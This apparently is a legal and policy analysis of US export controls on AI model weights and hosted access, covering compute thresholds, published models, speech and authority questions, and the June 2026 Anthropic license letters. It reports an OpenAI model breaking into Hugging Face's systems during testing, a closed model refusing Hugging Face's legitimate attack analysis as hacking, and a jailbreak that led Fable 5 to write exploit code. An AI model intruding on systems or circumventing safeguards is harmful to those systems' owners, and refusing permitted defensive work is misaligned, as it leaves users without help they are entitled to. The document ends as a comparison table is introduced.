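BIS's case for controlling weights rested on how easy they are to copy. A 1-trillion-parameter model fits on a portable drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in under half an hour. BIS argued that one leak could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything the model can do, and that governments could hardly stop further copying. Developers build in safeguards against dangerous requests, such as for help making a chemical weapon, but these safeguards are easier to remove for someone who has the weights.

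BIS also meant the control to work with the chip rules. It reasoned that a hostile government could copy a model's architecture and code, but could not use the model without its weights or train its own weights without thousands of advanced chips. A government denied both the weights and the chips would therefore fall behind. BIS did not restrict hosted access, so that foreign customers could keep using even the most advanced models. It also hoped that slowing the spread of each new generation of models would give governments and developers time to understand the risks.

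To identify the most dangerous models, BIS used the number of training operations as a proxy for capability. It relied on research showing that a model's performance depends largely on its number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computing power used in training. Researchers disagreed about the best balance between parameters and data, but BIS saw a consensus that, "given a fixed model architecture", more computing power goes with better performance. The measure was also practical because developers set a budget of operations before training, so they would know in advance whether a model would need a license.

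BIS set the threshold at 10^26 because models trained with less computing power were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so a US control on them would achieve little. It expected models above the threshold to make dangerous activities much easier. It cited agreement among government technical experts for this prediction, but no test results. The prediction may have been right, but the threshold was a judgment about the next generation of models, and no research on computing power shows that models become dangerous at 10^26.

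### Whether training compute still tracks capability

The condition about a fixed architecture means that a developer who uses the same methods with more computing power should get a better model. But two models trained with the same number of operations may not be equally capable, and a threshold chosen in 2025 may not identify the same level of danger in 2026, because better methods let developers reach a given capability with less computation. BIS acknowledged this when it noted that proprietary advances in algorithms had allowed closed developers to get more capability from the same computing resources.

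DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows how large the effect can be. It uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Days after BIS published its rule, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that came close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. ECCN 4E091 excluded both models anyway because they were published, but a developer could have used the same methods to make a closed model of similar ability far below the threshold.

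If better methods halve the computation needed for a given capability every year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 takes about 2.8 × 10^25 by November 2026. A model trained with the later methods would be no safer, but it would fall below the fixed threshold and so outside the control. BIS had no automatic way to lower the threshold, and its exclusion for closed models less capable than the best published one could only narrow the control. BIS did promise to consider better measures of capability as they became available.

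A fixed threshold can also cover too much. In the same rule, BIS limited the chips that certain approved data center companies could install in a country, and it meant those limits to stay about a year behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models. The limit per company was 633 million TPP at the start of 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027. A cluster of H200s at the 2025 limit, running at 40 percent of peak speed, would need about 73 days to perform 10^26 operations, and one at the 2027 limit would need about nine. BIS's forecast therefore implied that a training run that was exceptional in 2025 would soon be routine for companies well behind the leaders. The exclusion would have exempted many of the resulting models, but only if published models had kept pace.

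Reasoning at run time poses a different problem for the threshold, because none of that computation counts as training. Since late 2024, developers have offered models that work through a problem at length before answering, which can give much better answers to difficult questions. Running a language model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a 1-trillion-parameter model uses about 10^15 operations to produce a 500-token answer and about 10^17 if it first reasons for 50,000 tokens. Two users with the same weights can therefore get quite different performance from them, depending on how long the model reasons.

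A defender of the threshold can reply that long reasoning also needs chips, so the chip rules limit how many copies someone with stolen weights can run at length. Teaching a model to reason also takes training, and at least some of that would have counted toward 10^26. The reply is fair, but it relies on the controls on chips instead of the control on weights. BIS has since moved in that direction with its November 2026 restriction on data centers serving companies based in D:5 countries or Macau. The restriction starts at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s, and BIS aimed it at "training or running" advanced models.

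The relationship between training compute and capability is hard to test on current models because leading US developers generally do not publish how much compute their newest models took. Outsiders have to estimate it from the number of chips, the length of training or the price. It still seems safe to say that more training compute helps a developer who has good methods, and that a model trained with very little is unlikely to be among the best. A high compute threshold is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to examine. It is a weaker basis for deciding which models need a license, and a test of what a model can do would fit BIS's aims better. With such a test, however, a developer would learn whether it needed a license only after training the model, and the result could depend on how hard the testers tried.

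### Finding a violation

A file of model weights contains no reliable record of how the model was trained. Its size shows roughly how many parameters the model has, but not how many operations went into training or which chips performed them. If a foreign developer said that its model took 9 × 10^25 operations on hardware outside the EAR, an inspector could not disprove this from the file alone and would need purchase records, electricity bills, training logs or a witness.

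BIS had some answers to this. Governments can notice a data center large enough for such a training run even if they miss the model file. Chip suppliers know many of their customers, and red flag 28 would have led some cloud providers to ask questions before training began. Large companies also tend to follow such rules without being caught first, because they have other business in the United States to protect. These pressures work much better on established developers than on a thief or a government determined to hide a model.

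Knowing which chips trained a model also reveals little about what happens to its weights afterwards. The security guidelines in License Exception AIA were meant to prevent leaks where the weights are stored, which is probably more useful than trying to trace copies later. They did not protect weights stored in the United States, which a foreign intelligence service could also steal.

### The burden on allies

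Countries off the list had reason to object to the control. The list left out 17 of the 27 members of the European Union, including Poland and Portugal, as well as Switzerland, Israel and Singapore. A Polish company that trained a closed model above the threshold in Warsaw on lawfully bought chips would have needed a US license to send it to a customer in Germany, unless the customer qualified for License Exception AIA. The company would also have needed a license to move the model to its own office in Prague, and BIS would have reviewed that application under a presumption of denial.

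The rule gave foreign developers a reason to avoid American chips, because training a model on them brought its weights under US jurisdiction. Gayed (2026), writing for investors and in favor of the repeal, argues in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* that the control on weights drove allied governments to negotiate with other suppliers. But few developers could have avoided American chips at this scale, since chips outside the EAR were scarce. Any effect of the weights control is also hard to separate from that of the chip limits in the same rule, which affected far more buyers.

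BIS defended the worldwide requirement by arguing that even a trusted recipient in an allied country could have model weights stolen. It also expected the requirement to affect few models, and estimated that the whole rule, including the chip controls, would add only about 800 submissions to its workload. The main objection was that a foreign company would need permission from the U.S. government to use its own product, a burden the estimate does not measure.

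The protests had some effect. BIS decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule while industry and US partners and allies were objecting to its impact, according to Morrison Foerster.

### How the control ended

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but BIS gave exporters until 15 May to comply with most of it and until 15 January 2026 to comply with the security guidelines for storing weights. In the week of the May deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

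ECCN 4E091 and § 734.9(l) stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, with a compliance date that had passed. An exporter who read only the regulations would have concluded that a license was necessary. Under the announcement, exporters could expect no penalty, but it was only a statement of enforcement policy, which BIS could have changed. Morrison Foerster describes a lack of clarity during this period about parts of the rule that codified earlier BIS guidance.

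BIS removed ECCN 4E091 in its interim final rule of 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster confirms. BIS described the repeal as formalizing the decision it had announced in May 2025.

The other provisions on weights appear to be gone too. Gayed reports that BIS deleted § 734.9(l), red flag 28, the license requirement for weights in § 742.6, the definition of "model weights", and License Exception AIA with its list of favored destinations. The report comes from an investment newsletter, which is not the best authority on the text of a regulation, but it fits BIS's own list of the parts of the EAR that it amended, which includes every part that contained these provisions. Even if BIS had missed one of them, the answer for exporters would be the same. Section 734.9(l) applied only to weights in ECCN 4E091, and red flag 28 only to help with training such models, so neither can have any effect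 without that entry, and the definition imposes no requirement by itself.

BIS kept some of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide scope of § 734.9(h) and a license exception for companies that manufacture chips, according to Morrison Foerster. US technology can therefore still bring a chip made in Taiwan under the EAR wherever the chip is going, but training a model on that chip no longer brings the model's weights under the EAR. The Japanese company can now send even its model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations from Malaysia to the Indian hospital group without a US license, on the same terms as its smaller model.

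## Published weights and the limits on controlling them

The 2025 control on weights applied only to closed models. A developer that needed a license to sell its model to a hospital in India could have posted the same weights on a public website for anyone to download without a license. Published technology and software are not subject to the EAR, with no exception for models trained on controlled chips.

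### What counts as "published"

Under § 734.7 of the EAR, unclassified technology or software is "published" once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The August 2026 version, *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), lists several ways to publish, including subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences and posting on publicly available internet sites. BIS mentions no change to this section in the summary of its November rule.

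The definition of "published" covers both software and technology, so it applies to weights whichever category they fall under. Publication also overrides the usual grounds for jurisdiction, including location in the United States and US origin.

A model's license can affect whether its weights count as published. Many developers use standard open-source licenses, which let anyone pass the files on. Others limit how people may use the model. DeepSeek's original license for V3, for example, barred military use but allowed redistribution. A term like this restricts only use, so the weights probably still count as published. If a license forbids users to share the files, the weights are almost certainly not published.

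Many licenses allow redistribution only if the next user receives the same terms. A court is unlikely to treat this condition as a restriction on dissemination, although it is one if read literally, because most open-source software carries a similar condition and would then all come under export control. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, reads the EAR as exempting most technology released as open source.

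Some developers require people to fill out a form before downloading the weights. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)*, a guide to the term, describes a public website as one with "no access controls", which might rule out even a registration page. Section 734.7 is less strict, since it accepts subscriptions open to any individual who wants one. A form should therefore be acceptable if everyone who enters a name and an email address gets the file. A developer that reviews each application and turns some people away has not made its weights available to the public.

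Stolen weights are harder to classify. If a thief posts a closed model's weights online, anyone can download them, but the owner has not given up its right to stop people copying them. Section 734.7 does not specify who has to make an item available, so it is unclear whether these weights count as published.

### Chinese models on American websites

DeepSeek has described the hardware behind V3 in unusual detail. It reports training the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. Nvidia designed the H800 with slower links between chips so that it could be sold to Chinese buyers under the October 2022 chip rules. But its TPP is about the same as the H200's, and BIS's revised thresholds brought it under ECCN 3A090.a in late 2023. Selling H800s to DeepSeek now requires a license.

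DeepSeek posted the weights on Hugging Face, an American website where developers share models. A bank in New York can download them, run them on its own computers and send a copy to its branch in Frankfurt, and the file is not subject to the EAR at any point.

A more recent example is Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. A copy on a US server would have been subject to the EAR before the weights were published, but has not been since, whichever chips Moonshot used. Allegations that Chinese developers trained models on smuggled chips concern how they got the chips and don't affect whether the weights are published.

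Publication covers only the file that the developer released. If the New York bank fine-tunes Kimi K3 on its own records and keeps the result private, it has created a new, unpublished file in the United States. That file is subject to the EAR, although the bank could probably send it to most countries without a license.

### The two notes to ECCN 4E091

When BIS wrote the 2025 control, it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It expected that to change, and it added two notes to ECCN 4E091 that would have narrowed the control as such models appeared.

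Both notes used a reference figure, called R here. R was the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, using the most efficient published methods. Capability meant performance on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. R could rise when someone published a better model, but BIS specified that it should not fall when methods improved. A developer could use government guidance or technical opinions, if there were any, to work out whether its model was exempt, or it could ask BIS for a classification.

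Note 2 exempted any closed model trained with fewer than R operations. The entry already excluded models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so Note 2 had an effect only once R passed 10^26.

Note 1 exempted published models and also models that someone had derived from them with a limited amount of further training:

limit on further training = the larger of 2.5 × 10^25 and R ÷ 4

In its explanation of the rule, BIS gave the fixed amount as 2 × 10^25, but the regulation itself has 2.5 × 10^25.

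| R | R ÷ 4 | Further training allowed under Note 1 | Closed models outside the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Below 10^26, as without Note 2 |
| 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | Below 2 × 10^26 |

With R at 4 × 10^25, Note 1 would rarely have mattered. A developer that added the full 2.5 × 10^25 to a published model of that size would have reached 6.5 × 10^25, which is below the 10^26 threshold anyway.

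The limit becomes important when R is 2 × 10^26. Suppose a company in Texas starts from a published model trained with that many operations. If it adds 4 × 10^25 and keeps the result closed, the total is well above the threshold, but Note 1 exempts the model. If it instead adds 6 × 10^25, the model is controlled, and the company needs a license or an exception to send the weights to any country.

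One company's release could also have removed the license requirement for another company's model. Say a developer had trained a closed model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and needed a license to export it. If a competitor in China then published a model that raised R to 2 × 10^26, the developer would no longer have needed the license. BIS accepted this because there would be no reason to steal a closed model when a better one was free.

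The notes did not always match that reasoning, because they were based on operation counts and not on a direct comparison of the two models. A developer with good secret methods could have used fewer than R operations to train a closed model more capable than anything published, and Note 2 would have exempted it. An inefficient developer could have used 2 × 10^26 operations on a model worse than DeepSeek's and still needed a license, because DeepSeek's efficient methods kept R low. BIS simplified the note when it described the exclusion as covering closed models less powerful than the best open one.

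BIS also treated published models more favorably as a source of training data. Under a technical note to the entry, if more than 10 percent of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were closed, the developer also had to count the operations used to train it. A company that used 3 × 10^25 operations to distill a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have had to count at least 2.3 × 10^26. If it had distilled a published model of the same size, it would have counted only the operations used for its own training and for generating the data.

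This technical note closed much of the gap that distillation would otherwise have left in the control. Its wording also covered the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, because earlier versions of the same model counted as a source of data.

### Arguments over leaving published models free

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, reported on open-weight models. It found too little evidence to justify restricting them and advised the government to monitor the risks. BIS cited the report in the AI Diffusion Rule and gave its own reasons for not controlling published weights. Small research groups use them to study safety, small companies build products such as translation tools on them, and governments can examine them for dangers. BIS also thought the best open models were weaker than the best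 closed ones. It concluded that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now".

Kimi K3 weakens the last of those reasons. Just Security reports that it scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than comparable American models. BIS is concerned that a thief can copy stolen weights and remove their safeguards, and these concerns apply equally to a published model with the same abilities.

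Some critics object specifically to Chinese models. In a July 2026 letter to the commerce secretary, Senator Cotton's office warned that defense contractors write software with Cursor, a coding tool whose agent is based on the Chinese model Kimi, and asserted that Chinese models produce more vulnerable code for American users. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a congressional commission on China, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements and then to more adoption. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, the open models of the Chinese company Alibaba.

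Supporters of open weights can point to a security incident in 2026, when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. Hugging Face asked a closed American model to help analyze the attack, but it refused because the request looked like hacking. Hugging Face then successfully used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others backed a letter on 24 July urging the government to preserve access to downloadable models, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*. Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company opposed a blanket ban and preferred controls based on capability and the risk of misuse.

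The US government has considered several restrictions on Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 officials discussed:

- adding Chinese AI developers to the Entity List
- an executive order that would make US companies guarantee the security of any Chinese model they hosted and accept liability for a breach
- rules under the Commerce Department's powers to protect domestic supply chains.

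Officials who wanted to avoid stifling innovation stopped all three, but interest revived after the release of Kimi K3.

Export controls are a poor fit for most of these aims, because they restrict what leaves the United States and the concern is what Americans download. An Entity List designation alone seems unlikely to cut off US access to a developer's models, though Axios's source believed it effectively would. The listing would require a license to send the developer items subject to the EAR, but someone who downloads a public file sends the developer no such items. The listing might still frighten companies away, and it could stop them from sharing unpublished code with the developer. Supply-chain rules would restrict American users more directly.

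The Atlantic Council, a think tank, prefers narrower measures, such as prosecuting theft of trade secrets, limiting access to chips and not buying certain models for government use. Just Security proposes safety tests that every capable model would have to pass before entering the US market. Testing addresses concerns about dangerous abilities better than a ban on Chinese models does, because a model that can help design a biological weapon is just as dangerous if it is American. But testing would be hard to apply to a file that people can already download from servers abroad.

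### Whether weights are speech

A rule requiring permission to publish weights would almost certainly face a First Amendment challenge. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required licenses to post encryption software online.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. As an essay in Lawfare recounts, the State Department refused permission for both. Bernstein sued, and a federal district court held that the paper and the source code were both speech. It ruled that the export restriction on the paper was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get government approval before speaking. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for Bernstein in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the court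 never issued a new decision.

The other case is stronger precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed book chapter containing code without a license, but not the same code in electronic form. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the rules. It also accepted that when the government regulates code, the code's function matters as well as its expression.

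Weights differ from source code because people don't write them and can't read them. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that weights generally express nothing, and that a limit on transmitting them targets their function. It adds that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even for source code. Another Lawfare essay argues instead for strict scrutiny of rules on language models, which developers train on a large body of human speech. Under strict scrutiny, the government would have to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of protecting it.

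The first argument seems stronger for a bare file of numbers, but developers usually publish more than that, including code and a paper. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that restricting open release would be a prior restraint. A rule limited to the weights would therefore be easier to defend than one that also covered the research behind them.

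Even under a more lenient test, the government would still have to show in court that the restriction actually serves its purpose. That would be hard to show if a Chinese developer had already published an equally capable model, because stopping an American developer from publishing would not keep that capability from anyone.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats the First Amendment status of weights as unclear and proposes that any licensing system include the amendment's protections regardless. Since *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court has required licensing schemes that clearly involve speech to provide a quick decision and prompt court review, and to place the burden of proof on the government. BIS's ordinary licensing would need changes to meet that standard, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts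 it from the usual law on judicial review of agency decisions.

### Whether BIS has the authority

In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS relied on its general powers under the Export Control Reform Act to list items, require licenses for them and take other necessary action that the law does not prohibit. Those powers give it a reasonable basis for controlling closed weights, if weights count as software or technology.

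BIS also has some discretion to control published weights. It has already made two exceptions to § 734.7. Published encryption software stays subject to the EAR unless it meets certain conditions. Some files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a firearm also stay subject to the EAR. The firearm exception is the better precedent for weights, because it covers files that matter mainly for what a machine can do with them. BIS could write a similar exception for weights above a certain level of capability.

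A court might still want clearer permission from Congress. The Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in 2024, and it expects clear congressional authority for rules of great economic or political importance. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Court's rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. A control on general-purpose models used by thousands of companies would be much easier to challenge on these grounds than a control on gun files.

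Congress has considered giving BIS that authority. The ENFORCE Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in May 2024, would have amended the Export Control Reform Act to give the Commerce Department express power over exports of AI systems. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it, but that Congress ended without passing it. BIS issued its control on closed weights days later, so it evidently thought its existing powers covered them.

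Two more recent proposals address other problems and, as reported, would not require a license to publish weights. A draft bill by Representative Bill Huizenga would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models by querying them, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). The government would then consider sanctions through the Commerce Department's blacklist or the president's emergency economic powers. The proposed Great American AI Act would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, run a network of outside auditors to test models.

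Congress has barred the president from using emergency powers to restrict trade in "informational materials", and in 2020 a federal judge relied partly on that limit to block restrictions on TikTok. A developer or user could argue that this limit also covers published weights.

Even with full authority, BIS would have trouble controlling a model after its release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC, in remarks reposted on Slashdot, that banning Chinese open models is "ultimately impossible" because their weights are freely available online. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For an American developer, the obvious chokepoint is just before publication. Kimi K3 has already been published, so a new exception to § 734.7 would mainly restrict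 Hugging Face and American companies with offices abroad. People elsewhere could still download the model from servers in China.

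## Hosted access to models, and the June 2026 license letters

Most people who use closed models never receive the weights. When a lawyer in Toronto queries a model running on a server in Virginia, only the question and the answer cross the border. Under long-standing BIS guidance, this is not an export of the model, so the developer needs no license to serve the lawyer, whichever chips it used for training. In June 2026, the Commerce Department nevertheless required a license before any foreign person could use two models from the American developer Anthropic, and Anthropic shut both off worldwide. The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later, and no court ruled on whether it had been lawful.

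### BIS's opinions on hosted software

Companies can ask BIS how the EAR applies to particular facts, and BIS replies in a letter called an advisory opinion. The *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) addresses the facts closest to hosted access to a model. A company had asked about an online store whose customers used all the features of applications on the provider's servers without downloading them. BIS answered that "there is no export of software" in this case. The foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, while the program stays on the server.

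Some of the software was encryption software that BIS restricts when the customer is a foreign government. BIS saw no basis for requiring a license even for those customers, because there was no export. The reasoning therefore also applies to listed software. If a hosted model counts as software, foreigners can use it without a license even when the developer would need one to send them the weights.

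The 2014 opinion followed one from 2009 on renting computing power and another from 2011 on deemed exports. DeButts (2014), writing on a legal blog, read the three together as a guide to serving foreign customers from the cloud without export authorization. According to the law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS's position applies only if users cannot download the software and do not receive any code, license key or controlled technology.

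BIS also qualified its opinions on hosted software. In 2014 it noted that there "may be export of technology in this context", since the server's output could itself be controlled information. In its 2009 opinion, it warned that US persons need a license to knowingly provide a service that directly assists missile programs in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere, even when the service is not subject to the EAR. A developer that knew a foreign customer was using its chatbot to design a nerve agent could not rely on the opinions about hosted software.

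The AI Diffusion Rule took the same approach. BIS stated that the rule "imposes no new restrictions" on access through applications and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. Its repeal left the older advisory opinions in place. Wiley reads the November 2026 rule as narrowing BIS's position on remote access without overturning it.

### The letter of 12 June

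Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was the public version and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

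At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent it. Bloomberg published the text four days later. The letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that it now needs a license for transactions that the regulations would otherwise allow without one. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

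HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a trade news item, lists what needed a license:

- sending or taking either model out of the United States in any manner
- sending it from one foreign country to another, or transferring it within one
- releasing it to a foreign person in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

Anthropic could apply for licenses through BIS's usual online portal. The requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it in another letter. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, reports that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failure to comply.

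This list doesn't mention querying a model over a network, but Anthropic took the letter to cover hosted access. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described an order to suspend "all access" by any foreign national, inside or outside the country. The law firm Mayer Brown read the letter the same way in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

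Lutnick's next letter, on 26 June, supports them. It allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to certain organizations and their foreign employees. These organizations used the model as a hosted service, so this access would not have required his permission if the first letter had covered only the weights.

### How Anthropic responded

Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, the company disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic complied with the order but objected to the recall of a commercial product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

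Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Tasks stopped partway through at companies that had built the models into their daily work. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

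The letter also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, so it could have kept some of the company's own researchers away from the model they needed to fix. Rozenshtein, a law professor, pointed out this risk in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

### The reasons for the letter

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to make a model do something its safeguards should block.

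Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found the jailbreak. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his account, which Rozenshtein summarizes, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

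Anthropic answered that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing special. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The order hurt Anthropic more than any other company, but other people can test the models it named, so its results are fairly good evidence that this jailbreak was minor. They are weaker evidence about future jailbreaks, and Anthropic itself thinks someone will probably find one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

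More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. Some also saw the decision as political. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict competing models with similar hacking abilities.

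Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, he replied, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks, and named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the office that does such assessments. Anthropic says the center's researchers have since tested its safeguards, both the original and improved versions, and agree that both are extraordinarily strong.

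### How the restriction ended

Lutnick first relaxed the control for Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter of 26 June, which let Anthropic provide the model without a license to organizations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. Anthropic described the listed organizations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the original order.

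Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. The company says the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and a share of its computing power for testing.

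On 30 June Lutnick lifted the control entirely, announcing that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick relied on commitments from Anthropic when he withdrew the license requirements. The company agreed to detect and report security risks, disclose malicious activity involving the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The department reserved the right to require licenses again if Anthropic failed to meet those commitments or circumstances changed.

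The June letters therefore no longer restrict either model, but other developers know they could receive a similar letter. An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary process in which developers can show a model to the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models from companies that do not follow that process. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on the day of the second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. A developer that wants to avoid a letter has a strong reason to accept such a limit, even though no regulation requires it.

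### Whether Commerce had the authority

Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which provides for interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. The section allows BIS to impose an interim control by informing a person that a license is required. But it applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment, and Kessler testified that the letter went through no interagency review. The department could answer that this process concerns broad fields of technology, not single products. BIS asked for public comment on artificial intelligence as a possible emerging technology in 2018, but that request alone did not complete the process.

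The other provision he cited, § 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for specific exports of any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk of military intelligence use or diversion. The rule concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, but the letter applied to foreign persons of every nationality. The risk of diversion can justify a worldwide requirement, because a buyer in a friendly country can pass an item on. This argument works well for a file of weights but is weaker for hosted access, where a customer in Canada has no file to pass on and the provider can close the account.

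Both provisions also require an export, a reexport, a transfer or a release. When the lawyer in Toronto uses a model in Virginia, nobody sends the model to Canada. If the foreign user is inside the United States, a deemed export requires the release of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS explained in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access that reveals nothing about the underlying technology. Someone who types a prompt does not see the weights, the architecture or the source code.

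The department's best reply is that a foreign company can distill a model through hosted access. Anthropic has itself warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extract abilities from its models this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, letting people collect them might amount to releasing it. But the EAR doesn't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it, slowly and imperfectly. It would be strange to treat a hosted model's answers more strictly than a complete program that the recipient can reverse-engineer.

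The House has also acted as if existing law does not cover remote access. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The vote is only modest evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency may already have. But it is consistent with three BIS opinions that were still on the agency's website when Lutnick sent the letter.

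The letter had a stronger legal basis for employees who handled the weights themselves, though the department still had to assume that weights are technology and not something like object code. Mayer Brown adds that the EAR define technology as information "required" for the development, production or use of some item, and that the letter did not identify the item. The definition lists "models" as an example, but the word has been there since at least 1996, long before models like these existed.

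Anthropic could have argued that Fable 5 was published. The Harvard Law Review essay calls the EAR's exclusion for widely available software a plausible way to avoid the controls, but the exclusion seems a poor fit because the public could use Fable 5 without being able to obtain the software or pass it on.

Sanctions law would have avoided some of these problems, since it can apply to services as well as items. The Treasury Department already restricts certain cloud-based services to Russia. But Lutnick did not rely on sanctions powers, which belong to a different agency under a different statute. Sanctions law also has an exemption for informational materials that the EAR lack.

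On balance, ordinary hosted access is probably not an export under the current rules, and the June order went beyond those rules by covering people who could only send questions to the models. A developer that received a similar letter would still be taking a serious risk by ignoring it.

### How a letter differs from a published rule

The table compares the June letter with two rules that BIS published for everyone.

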